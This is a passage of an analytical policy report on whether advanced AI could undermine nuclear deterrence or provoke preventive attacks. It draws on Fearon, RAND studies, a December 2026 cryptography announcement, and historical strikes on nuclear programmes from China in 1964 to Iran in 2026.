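AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals, such as faint sounds, a steel hull's disturbance of the local magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface as it moves. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) imagines large fleets of satellites looking for these wakes by radar. Other satellites would use lasers that can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. Hendrycks and colleagues include a "transparent ocean" among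 their possible superweapons, but they don't explain how AI would produce one.

The other side could respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keeping its real submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon passes on a suggestion from Andrew Lim, with whom he has written on deterrence, that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that countries would respond quickly, though. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all.

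AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles around Russia and China. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. In most unclassified models, an attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a system that narrowed the search would let it use far fewer warheads. But the defender can cheaply hang nets over roads, build decoys, hide launchers in tunnels and move them under cloud or at night, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

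Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all 110 is about 33 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it is about 90 per cent. In practice, failures would tend to cluster, because a decoy that works once may work fifty times. For a given accuracy, clustering would make a perfect strike more likely, but a failed strike would leave many more weapons intact.

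Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse such a strike, so the attacker would struggle to know its chances. A national air traffic system is also immensely complicated, but it runs every day and its engineers can learn from failures. A simulation of a first strike contains only what the attacker knows about the defender, which may leave out the tricks that matter. Lalwani makes the point by asking whether the president would believe someone who told him that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

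This seems to be Fearon's best argument, because a more intelligent system would not remove the problem. But it depends on leaders staying sceptical, and a president who had seen an AI system predict everything else correctly for several years might trust it about this too.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further and argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist also thinks AI could be a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence hold by making deception more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a weapon that might undermine deterrence, but before a first strike, the side that expects to be hit usually has the most to hide.

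Many academics think a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American policy has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, better AI could make American threats more believable even if some Chinese missiles would survive.

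Fearon accepts that if the defender changed nothing, AI could reduce the retaliation an attacker should expect. He thinks a deliberate attack on that basis is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. But a Chinese government that saw its deterrent weakening might want to stop the American AI programme long before a first strike could leave China unable to retaliate.

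### Cutting communications and blocking missiles

An attacker might instead try to disable the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might be good enough at finding holes in an enemy's defences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". Fearon replies to a longer version of Mitre's list of security problems. He recommends isolating nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks, and he would be surprised if encryption and printed tables of random codes could not protect the remaining radio links. He adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

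Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear forces, and the hardest to assess. Even a short delay in the enemy's response might help the rest of an attack. But the American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's orders in case Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war.

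Missile defence has about 30 minutes to stop warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors used against them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Fearon thinks a rival would find a way round even a perfect missile shield. The rival could release underwater drones near ports, or smuggle small bombs into the country as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks American missile defence is part of the reason.

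Fearon is probably right that a shield would not make its owner safe, but deterrence could survive and still become more dangerous. A government that found a rival's bomb hidden in one of its harbours would face a crisis at least as bad as the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. More ordinary precautions carry risks too. Winter-Levy mentions launchers that drive faster and have more accidents, and governments that let lower-ranking officers order a launch because they fear losing contact.

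### Whether cheap engineering would change the balance

All the defender's remedies cost money, and Pimpale thinks AI could make them unaffordable for a country that is behind. He compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is not worth building. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, it would be.

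Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then afford satellites to find submarines and launchers, tens of thousands of interceptors in space, and missiles accurate enough to use very small warheads. He estimates that a first strike with these weapons might kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the millions that older weapons would have killed. He thinks leaders might therefore be more willing to order one.

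His figures don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender could still add cheap decoys. His example requires a hundredfold cut. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where the direct cost of providing products and services makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending and the rest is research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing most of the direct costs. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, but a factor of ten still looks optimistic.

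His calculation also assumes the lagging country's costs stay the same. If Chinese models stay only months behind American ones, China would have similar engineering tools long before the United States could finish a fleet of satellites. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead that lasts for years, perhaps because the leader's AI speeds up its own research or because the other side has too few chips to run its models at scale.

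Winter-Levy says much of the dispute is about whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals adapt. If it does, a dangerous period begins. Rivals could see a new fleet of satellites or interceptors and respond to it, but they might not see a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already has. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think governments should take the possibility of a very fast jump in AI seriously even if it is unlikely, though they expect armed forces to change much more slowly than the technology.

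Visible and hidden advances would also affect the risk of preventive attack differently. A rival that can see a project has time to restore its deterrent, but also time to attack. It would get no warning of a hidden project and, knowing this, may start to suspect one when none exists.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses the AI found lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. In July, less than five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected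 systems in use.

Satellites could not have detected this in advance, because it required no new factory or test site. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when, so it presumably knew about the weaknesses before most other governments did. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the US government would also be the first to hear if an American model found a better way to track submarines.

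There are less worrying ways to read the same events. American agencies warned the public on 2 December, which also helped foreign governments protect themselves. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so others may be able to do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A discovery may therefore not stay exclusive for long, but repairs take longer. Replacement standards already exist, yet the two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to them, even after bringing the date forward by years.

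The findings provide very little information about nuclear command. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithm and did not mention nuclear forces. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the National Security Agency had urged operators of the government's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. That suggests concern about military communications in general, but it does not show that anyone could read or forge a launch order. The secrecy of printed random codes, if used properly, doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard, so Fearon's advice to use them still stands. His confidence that encryption could make the links impenetrable looks a little less justified than it did in 2025.

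Breaking a code also differs from finding a submarine. A codebreaker already has the coded message and lacks only a fast enough way to read it. Someone looking for a submarine may have no usable signal, and better mathematics can't recover information that no sensor collected. A codebreaker can also test a method on messages whose contents are already known, whereas nobody can test a disarming first strike. The December findings are therefore good evidence that AI can suddenly produce a capability of military value, but weak evidence that it could make such a strike possible.

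### What this means for a halt

If Fearon is right, the fear that a halt is meant to relieve is mostly mistaken. In the first section's worked example, a decisive advantage for A would leave B with none of the 900 at stake in later years. If B's nuclear weapons would instead let it keep 300, B would gain from attacking only if its losses from the war were less than 150q − 50. Even if B is certain that A will pull ahead, the largest loss it would accept from a war falls from 400 to 100, far less than it would lose in a nuclear war.

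A mistaken fear could still cause a war. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how close it actually is. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that can reliably find missile submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

In the original version of the example, the loser keeps nothing. If B is sure that A's project will succeed but unsure whether Fearon is right about what would follow, a costless attack is attractive unless B is at least about 89 per cent confident in Fearon's argument. If an attack would cost B 100, that threshold falls to about two-thirds. Doubts about Fearon's argument are therefore more likely to lead to low-cost sabotage than to open war, although sabotage could lead to war later.

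A worried government can also follow Fearon's advice and make its nuclear forces harder to destroy, which requires no agreement with other countries. This takes time, and a halt could provide some. But during a halt a country could still use the AI it already had to design radar satellites and interceptors, so an agreement meant to protect nuclear deterrence might have to limit those as well. Pimpale raises the possibility of such limits but doubts that the leading country would accept a treaty that benefited only its rival. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the leader benefits too, by avoiding an attack. That answer is much weaker if Fearon persuades the rival that it has no need to attack.

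Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in preventing this, though he expects it to be hard because the same research has large benefits. An agreement to prevent such use could be much narrower than a halt.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, but they still reject a moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same. Their objection is strongest if cheating could secure a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that AI would not end nuclear deterrence, cheating would gain a country less and harm its rival less, so both could accept a halt with weaker inspections,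 though they would also have less need for a halt.

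## Strikes on nuclear programmes and what they suggest about AI

Governments have several times had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. These decisions are the closest historical parallel to the one China might face over an American lead in AI. Governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out, and the countries they attacked usually had little ability to retaliate.

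### American plans against China, 1963–64

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what the administration considered doing about it. Much of the worry was political, since China's neighbours might defer to it more, and India and Japan might want their own bombs.

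In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, from sabotage and blockade to bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force was unrealistic, partly because China could sign a ban under pressure and break it later. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, suggested a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down.

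The planners also misunderstood what they would be attacking. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, and they mistook the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. In July 1963 American officials thought that plant was too small to make weapons-grade material, although it was only months from producing enough for a bomb. In late August 1964 the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year, but China tested its bomb on 16 October. Even a successful raid on Baotou alone could have left Lanzhou running.

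Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against an attack. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack might delay China's nuclear programme by four or five years. He expected that China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and thought it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He had argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia and that China would remain cautious. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, commented that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

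Washington also wanted Soviet help but did not get it. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest when an American envoy raised the subject in July 1963, and the Soviet ambassador turned Bundy down twice. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack it unprovoked and alone, and he approved. An election was weeks away, which gave him another reason to avoid a war. Burr and Richelson do not think anyone can know what Kennedy would have done.

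This history counts somewhat against the idea that fear of a rival's future weapon leads to an attack. Senior Americans had that fear, and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet the United States did not attack. Robert Johnson's work also helped to reduce the fear even while the Chinese programme was going well. A government worried about AI might change its mind in the same way, for example if it came to accept Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive. But nobody expected a few Chinese bombs to let China overpower the United States. A government that expected AI to let a rival overpower it would probably accept more risk to prevent that.

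### Soviet threats against China, 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, but the CIA put its arsenal at fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Moscow then offered border talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. In 1963 American officials had sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear programme.

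Soviet leaders feared China's army more than its nuclear weapons. China threatened to answer any attack with a long conventional war, and the Soviets could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon. Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though they may have considered a conventional one more seriously. He believes the Soviet threats were mainly meant to make China negotiate. Formal talks began on 20 October.

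The threats probably frightened Chinese leaders far more than Moscow intended. They had dismissed the early ones until the director of the CIA told reporters on 27 August that the Soviets had been asking other governments about a strike. They then expected a surprise attack on three dates within six weeks. When nothing happened on the second, they took this as a sign that the attack was still coming. Mao and other leaders left Beijing. Without first getting Mao's approval, the defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered China's nuclear forces on 18 October to prepare for launch, including a type of missile that was not yet operational.

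None of this visibly slowed the Chinese programme, which carried out two nuclear tests within a week that September. The Soviet Union had overwhelming nuclear superiority and was already fighting China on the border, yet it did not strike. That is probably the best historical reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's AI projects, since each can now do the other much more harm than China could do to the Soviet Union in 1969. But the episode also suggests that threats alone can be dangerous. A government that hinted at sabotaging data centres to win concessions could prompt its rival to put nuclear forces on alert.

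### Israel's attack on Osirak, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and there would have been another Holocaust. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel needed to destroy only one facility to delay the Iraqi programme, and he puts the deaths at ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

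The threat was less immediate than Begin made it sound. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use under international safeguards. According to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, the French government had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any weapons work.

Researchers disagree about what the raid achieved. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, but Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq by much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

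Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it might not have had one without the raid either. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some of Iraq's nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. The raid probably closed off one route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to get one and harder to monitor.

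Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it bombed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar that had not started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request for the United States to bomb the reactor. He later wrote that the strike would have been easy militarily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would have created "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned Israel for its strike.

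### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel said that Iran was getting dangerously close to a weapon, but American intelligence agencies had judged that March that Iran was not building one. The attackers thus knew much more about Iran's material than about its intentions. They also had an unusual opportunity, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before.

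A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. The Pentagon later said it could be as long as two years. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, says Israel incapacitated all three countries' programmes. This seems too strong for Iran. The bombing wrecked much of its equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Outsiders therefore knew less about the programme than before the attack.

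In February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in a much larger war. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann had listed this form of retaliation years earlier as a reason for American caution. If strikes only delay a nuclear programme, the attacker may have to keep attacking. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the 1981 raid, had concluded that later strikes would work less well because countries would disperse and harden their facilities.

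The two wars with Iran are also a reason not to read too much into American restraint towards China's nuclear programme in 1964. American presidents had threatened for years to use force against Iran without doing so, and many people had come to think they never would.

### Which programmes governments attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested statistically what makes governments attack nuclear programmes, or seriously consider it, using data from 1941 to 2000 on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The three main predictors were a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country building the bomb, and divergent foreign policy interests. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This rules out a calculation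 error but does not show that the pattern would hold for new cases.

The number of cases is small. Fuhrmann's later survey counts "more than a dozen" occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Several took place during the same few wars. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a Norwegian heavy water plant that supplied Germany, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian power station at Bushehr. Outside wars that were already under way, Fuhrmann finds only a handful of bombings. He also describes some attacks that almost happened, including one on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta that Indira Gandhi approved in the 1980s and India called off at the last minute.

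In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. That would be alarming if it applied to AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fuhrmann later wrote that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India feared condemnation. The statistical result also comes from countries whose retaliation would not have been nuclear, so it is poor evidence about China and the United States.

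The predictors are mixed for the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge on many issues. Every strike that Fuhrmann lists on a country without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, so on this pattern an American attack on China would be more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. But his explanation is that other governments find autocracies less predictable, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to find American democracy reassuring.

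### How AI differs as a target

No country has attacked the homeland nuclear programme of a power able to retaliate with large nuclear forces. The closest case was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme. A war was under way, the two countries were already exchanging threats, and the missiles landed far from their target.

In most of the important cases, a stronger country was also considering an attack on a weaker one, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's argument the weaker side attacks the leader. Weaker countries have considered such attacks in a few cases. Egypt, for example, had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967 but did not carry them out. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence about whether the United States would attack a Chinese project that was catching up than about whether China would attack an American one that was pulling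 ahead.

AI would also be harder to stop by bombing. Osirak was one reactor, while frontier AI depends on many large data centres, which belong to several competing companies and also serve ordinary customers. Suppose a company is training a model at ten equal sites and needs four more months. If an attack destroyed six sites and the work could continue on the other four, training would take ten months. If the company could also take over four similar sites that were serving customers, training would take five months, and the attack would have delayed it by only one.

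However, even a short delay might matter more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons. China's bomb would have been about as useful to China in 1968 as it was in 1964, but in a race for a decisive advantage, coming second might be worth very little. If the leader is only months ahead, a six-month delay could let its rival catch up or overtake it. The obvious reply would be for the leader to destroy the attacker's data centres too.

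A finished model would also be hard to destroy, because its owner could keep copies in several places, and bombing the building where the company trained it would not remove them. Iran's missing uranium posed a similar problem, since it may have outlasted the plants that made it, but uranium cannot be copied as a model can. To prevent a particular model from existing, an attacker would have to act before training finished and know which of several projects mattered. American analysts got a comparable question wrong about China in 1964, despite having satellites and spy planes.

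An attack on commercial data centres might also cut off hospitals, banks and other customers unconnected to the project, which could make it harder to keep the conflict limited. RAND researchers have set out other variables that a government would have to weigh before attacking an AI programme. Many nuclear facilities were attacked during wars that had other causes, so an attack on a data centre may be most likely after a war has begun, perhaps over Taiwan.

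### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments tried to prevent a nuclear arms race by agreement. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. They thought inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national programme from a military one. If the authority alone could lawfully do such work, any national plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, and other countries would have some warning.

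Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

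Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, trusting the Americans to disarm later. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Talks did not solve this commitment problem. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

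The order of steps may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin had already started a crash programme and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. The Soviets also expected countries friendly to the United States to dominate the new authority. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

A halt to AI development would avoid some of these difficulties. The United States and China both have advanced programmes and could stop on the same day, so neither would have to give up a monopoly first. Both also have nuclear weapons, so either could probably survive if the other cheated for a while before being caught, which the Soviet Union could not be sure of in 1946. And neither would need a vote to punish a violation, because it could resume its own work.

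But the dispute over inspection could easily return. China might not want to show foreigners where its most important data centres are before it knew that American companies had stopped, and American officials might refuse to agree to a halt before they had seen those data centres. The two governments could try to resolve this by opening a few sites at a time as each paused more of its work, if the means of checking were good enough.

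China could also object that a halt would leave the United States with the better models indefinitely. The Soviet Union objected similarly to Baruch's plan, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after their government had given its bombs up. The United States has a much smaller lead in AI than it had in nuclear weapons then, which should make China's objection easier to answer. It would become harder to answer if the lead grew during negotiations.

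## RAND's study of preventive attack and its crisis exercises

The nuclear cases leave open whether a government would use force over AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025) took up that question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They drew on three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might turn into war, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a country would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Katzke and Futerman mostly worry about the second kind of war, in which China attacks an American project before it succeeds.

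### What a government would weigh

RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted its main points in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). In the study, the risk of attack depends on four variables: the shift in power that a government expects, how well an attack would work, what the government would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

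The expected shift matters most when leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a reason to expect some delay. A country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would be unworkable.

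An attack would also have to succeed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that nobody could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The RAND study recommends making such an attack harder by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, at least if AGI turns out to depend on very large data centres.

The main reason to expect restraint between the United States and China is the damage a war could do, since both have nuclear weapons. But *Triple Risk* points out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and suggests that a government might take a similar risk rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", in which they rapidly improve themselves.

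The worked example in this report's first section left out the fourth variable. Conflict here includes both war and the excessive demands a rival might make once it is stronger. A government that thinks war is coming anyway has less to gain by waiting. In the example, if B gives A an even chance of a decisive advantage, B will attack if its losses from war would be less than 175. Now suppose B also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a later war that would bring the same losses, without changing what it could otherwise expect to get. Waiting would then avoid only half the expected losses from war, so B would attack if those losses would be less than 350. Better relations over trade or Taiwan could therefore reduce the danger even if neither country slowed its AI work.

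### Why the leader might attack

The four variables suggest why a country that already had AGI might be more willing to fight than one that feared its rival would get it. It would know that the technology worked, instead of having to go to war on a forecast. It would also be attacking a less advanced programme, and might use AGI to plan the attack or find weaknesses in the other side's networks. If AGI had improved its defences, it might fear retaliation less.

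The same stakes can produce very different decisions. In the example, an even split of the later stakes is worth 450 to each side. A country that expects to be overpowered stands to lose that 450, and so does a country with a monopoly if its rival catches up and takes half of the 900. Suppose the country that is behind gives its rival a 50 per cent chance of success and thinks an attack would cut that to 25 per cent. Leaving concessions aside, the attack is worth a quarter of 450, or about 113. If the country with the monopoly is 90 per cent sure that its rival will catch up, and expects an attack to reduce that to 30 per cent, its attack is worth 60 per cent of 450, or 270.

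The record of strikes on nuclear programmes fits this fairly well, since it was usually the stronger country that considered attacking. The closest case of a monopoly does not fit, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Its arsenal was tiny at first, so an early attack might well have failed. A country with AGI could be in a much stronger position. But if it were strong enough, it could demand that its rival stop, and the rival would probably have to agree. War is most likely if AGI gives an advantage worth protecting but too small to make the other side give in.

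A monopoly might also be hard to recognise. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. A president who could not tell whether China already had a comparable system would have less reason to fight to keep China from getting one. If Chinese models stayed only months behind, the president would also have very little time to decide whether to attack. One attack would probably not be enough. Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice within a year, and Iran had far fewer resources to rebuild with than China would.

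### What this means for a halt

If Burdette and Demelash are right, Katzke and Futerman's argument gives the United States less reason to want a halt than it gives China. An American government that expected to develop AGI first would have less reason to fear an attack before then, and afterwards it would largely be the one deciding whether to attack. China would be the more likely target if it kept developing AGI after the United States had succeeded.

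This depends on the leading country being confident of winning. With a lead of only a few months, American officials could not be sure which side would end up with the monopoly, and they might want a halt for the same reason as China.

The low probability of war also affects how bad a war must be to justify a halt. In the earlier table of payoffs, racing alone was worth 5 and a joint halt was worth 4. If war was worth −5, a risk of just over one in ten was enough to make a joint halt the better choice. If the risk is only 3 per cent, war has to be worth about −28. A nuclear war could easily be that bad on a scale where the difference between a joint halt and a joint race is 2, but the loss of a few data centres could not. Someone who accepts the RAND finding can therefore still favour a halt to avoid war, but mainly because of the small chance of a very large war.

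A halt would probably have to begin before either country had AGI. If one already had it, a halt would require the other to accept its rival's monopoly for as long as the agreement lasted. The country without AGI would have good reason to refuse, and its rival might treat the refusal as grounds for an attack.

A halt that started earlier would stop the rival from catching up, which is much of what the leader might otherwise go to war for. This may be the best argument for a halt with American officials who care more about keeping their lead than about avoiding a Chinese strike, but the same advantage would make China suspicious.

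The recommendation to harden data centres has a similar problem. Each country would have less to gain from attacking if both did it, but if only the leader did, its data centres would be safer from retaliation and attacking its rival would look less risky.

### How uncertainty affects the decision

The RAND researcher Karl Mueller examined the decision to attack in *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), drawing on past shifts in power between states and on the spread of nuclear weapons. He considered leaders who expect to lose the race and leaders who have won it and then face a challenge. In his view, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is.

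Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders think they can safely wait. Suppose a government believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project is a real threat, which would mean a loss of 450 unless the project was stopped. An attack would certainly stop it, but with a loss of 100. Never attacking has an expected loss of 135, so attacking now looks better. But if the government could wait until it knew whether the threat was real, and could still attack then, its expected loss would be only 30. If it was too late to attack by then, the expected loss would be 135, as before. Waiting is therefore better if the government thinks it has more than a one in three chance of still being able to attack once it knows.

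Uncertainty therefore makes leaders more cautious if they expect a warning, but more likely to attack if they don't. A halt with inspections could help even if inspectors couldn't answer every question about a rival's programme, as long as they would notice a restart early enough for the other side to respond.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws a different lesson from uncertainty in the RAND and Perry World House collection that also includes Fearon's chapter. The editors summarise her as arguing that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither country knows what the other can do (Kreps and colleagues). She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument is a real problem for a halt, which could prolong that period for years. But it seems to depend mostly on transparency, and countries in an all-out race would have strong reasons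 to hide what they were doing. A halt with inspections might provide more transparency. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

Clark noticed that if the RAND study is right that leaders are more likely to attack when they believe AGI is powerful, then explaining its power to them could make war more likely. *Triple Risk* similarly suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which might reduce the risk of preventive war.

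To persuade governments to stop, supporters of a halt have to convince them that a rival could gain a decisive advantage. If they succeed in that but fail to get an agreement, they may have made an attack more likely. Staying quiet would not be much safer, though. The companies building these systems describe their power in public, and the American and Chinese governments have already agreed to talk about "super intelligence". Leaders who first took the danger seriously in the middle of a crisis would have little time to negotiate. People who warn governments about a decisive advantage would probably do better to explain Fearon's doubts about it too.

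### What RAND learned from its exercises

RAND has also used exercises to study how people would behave in such a crisis. In one year, according to Rich Girven, it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each run lasted two hours, and the total came to more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people per run. RAND designed the exercises to simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president.

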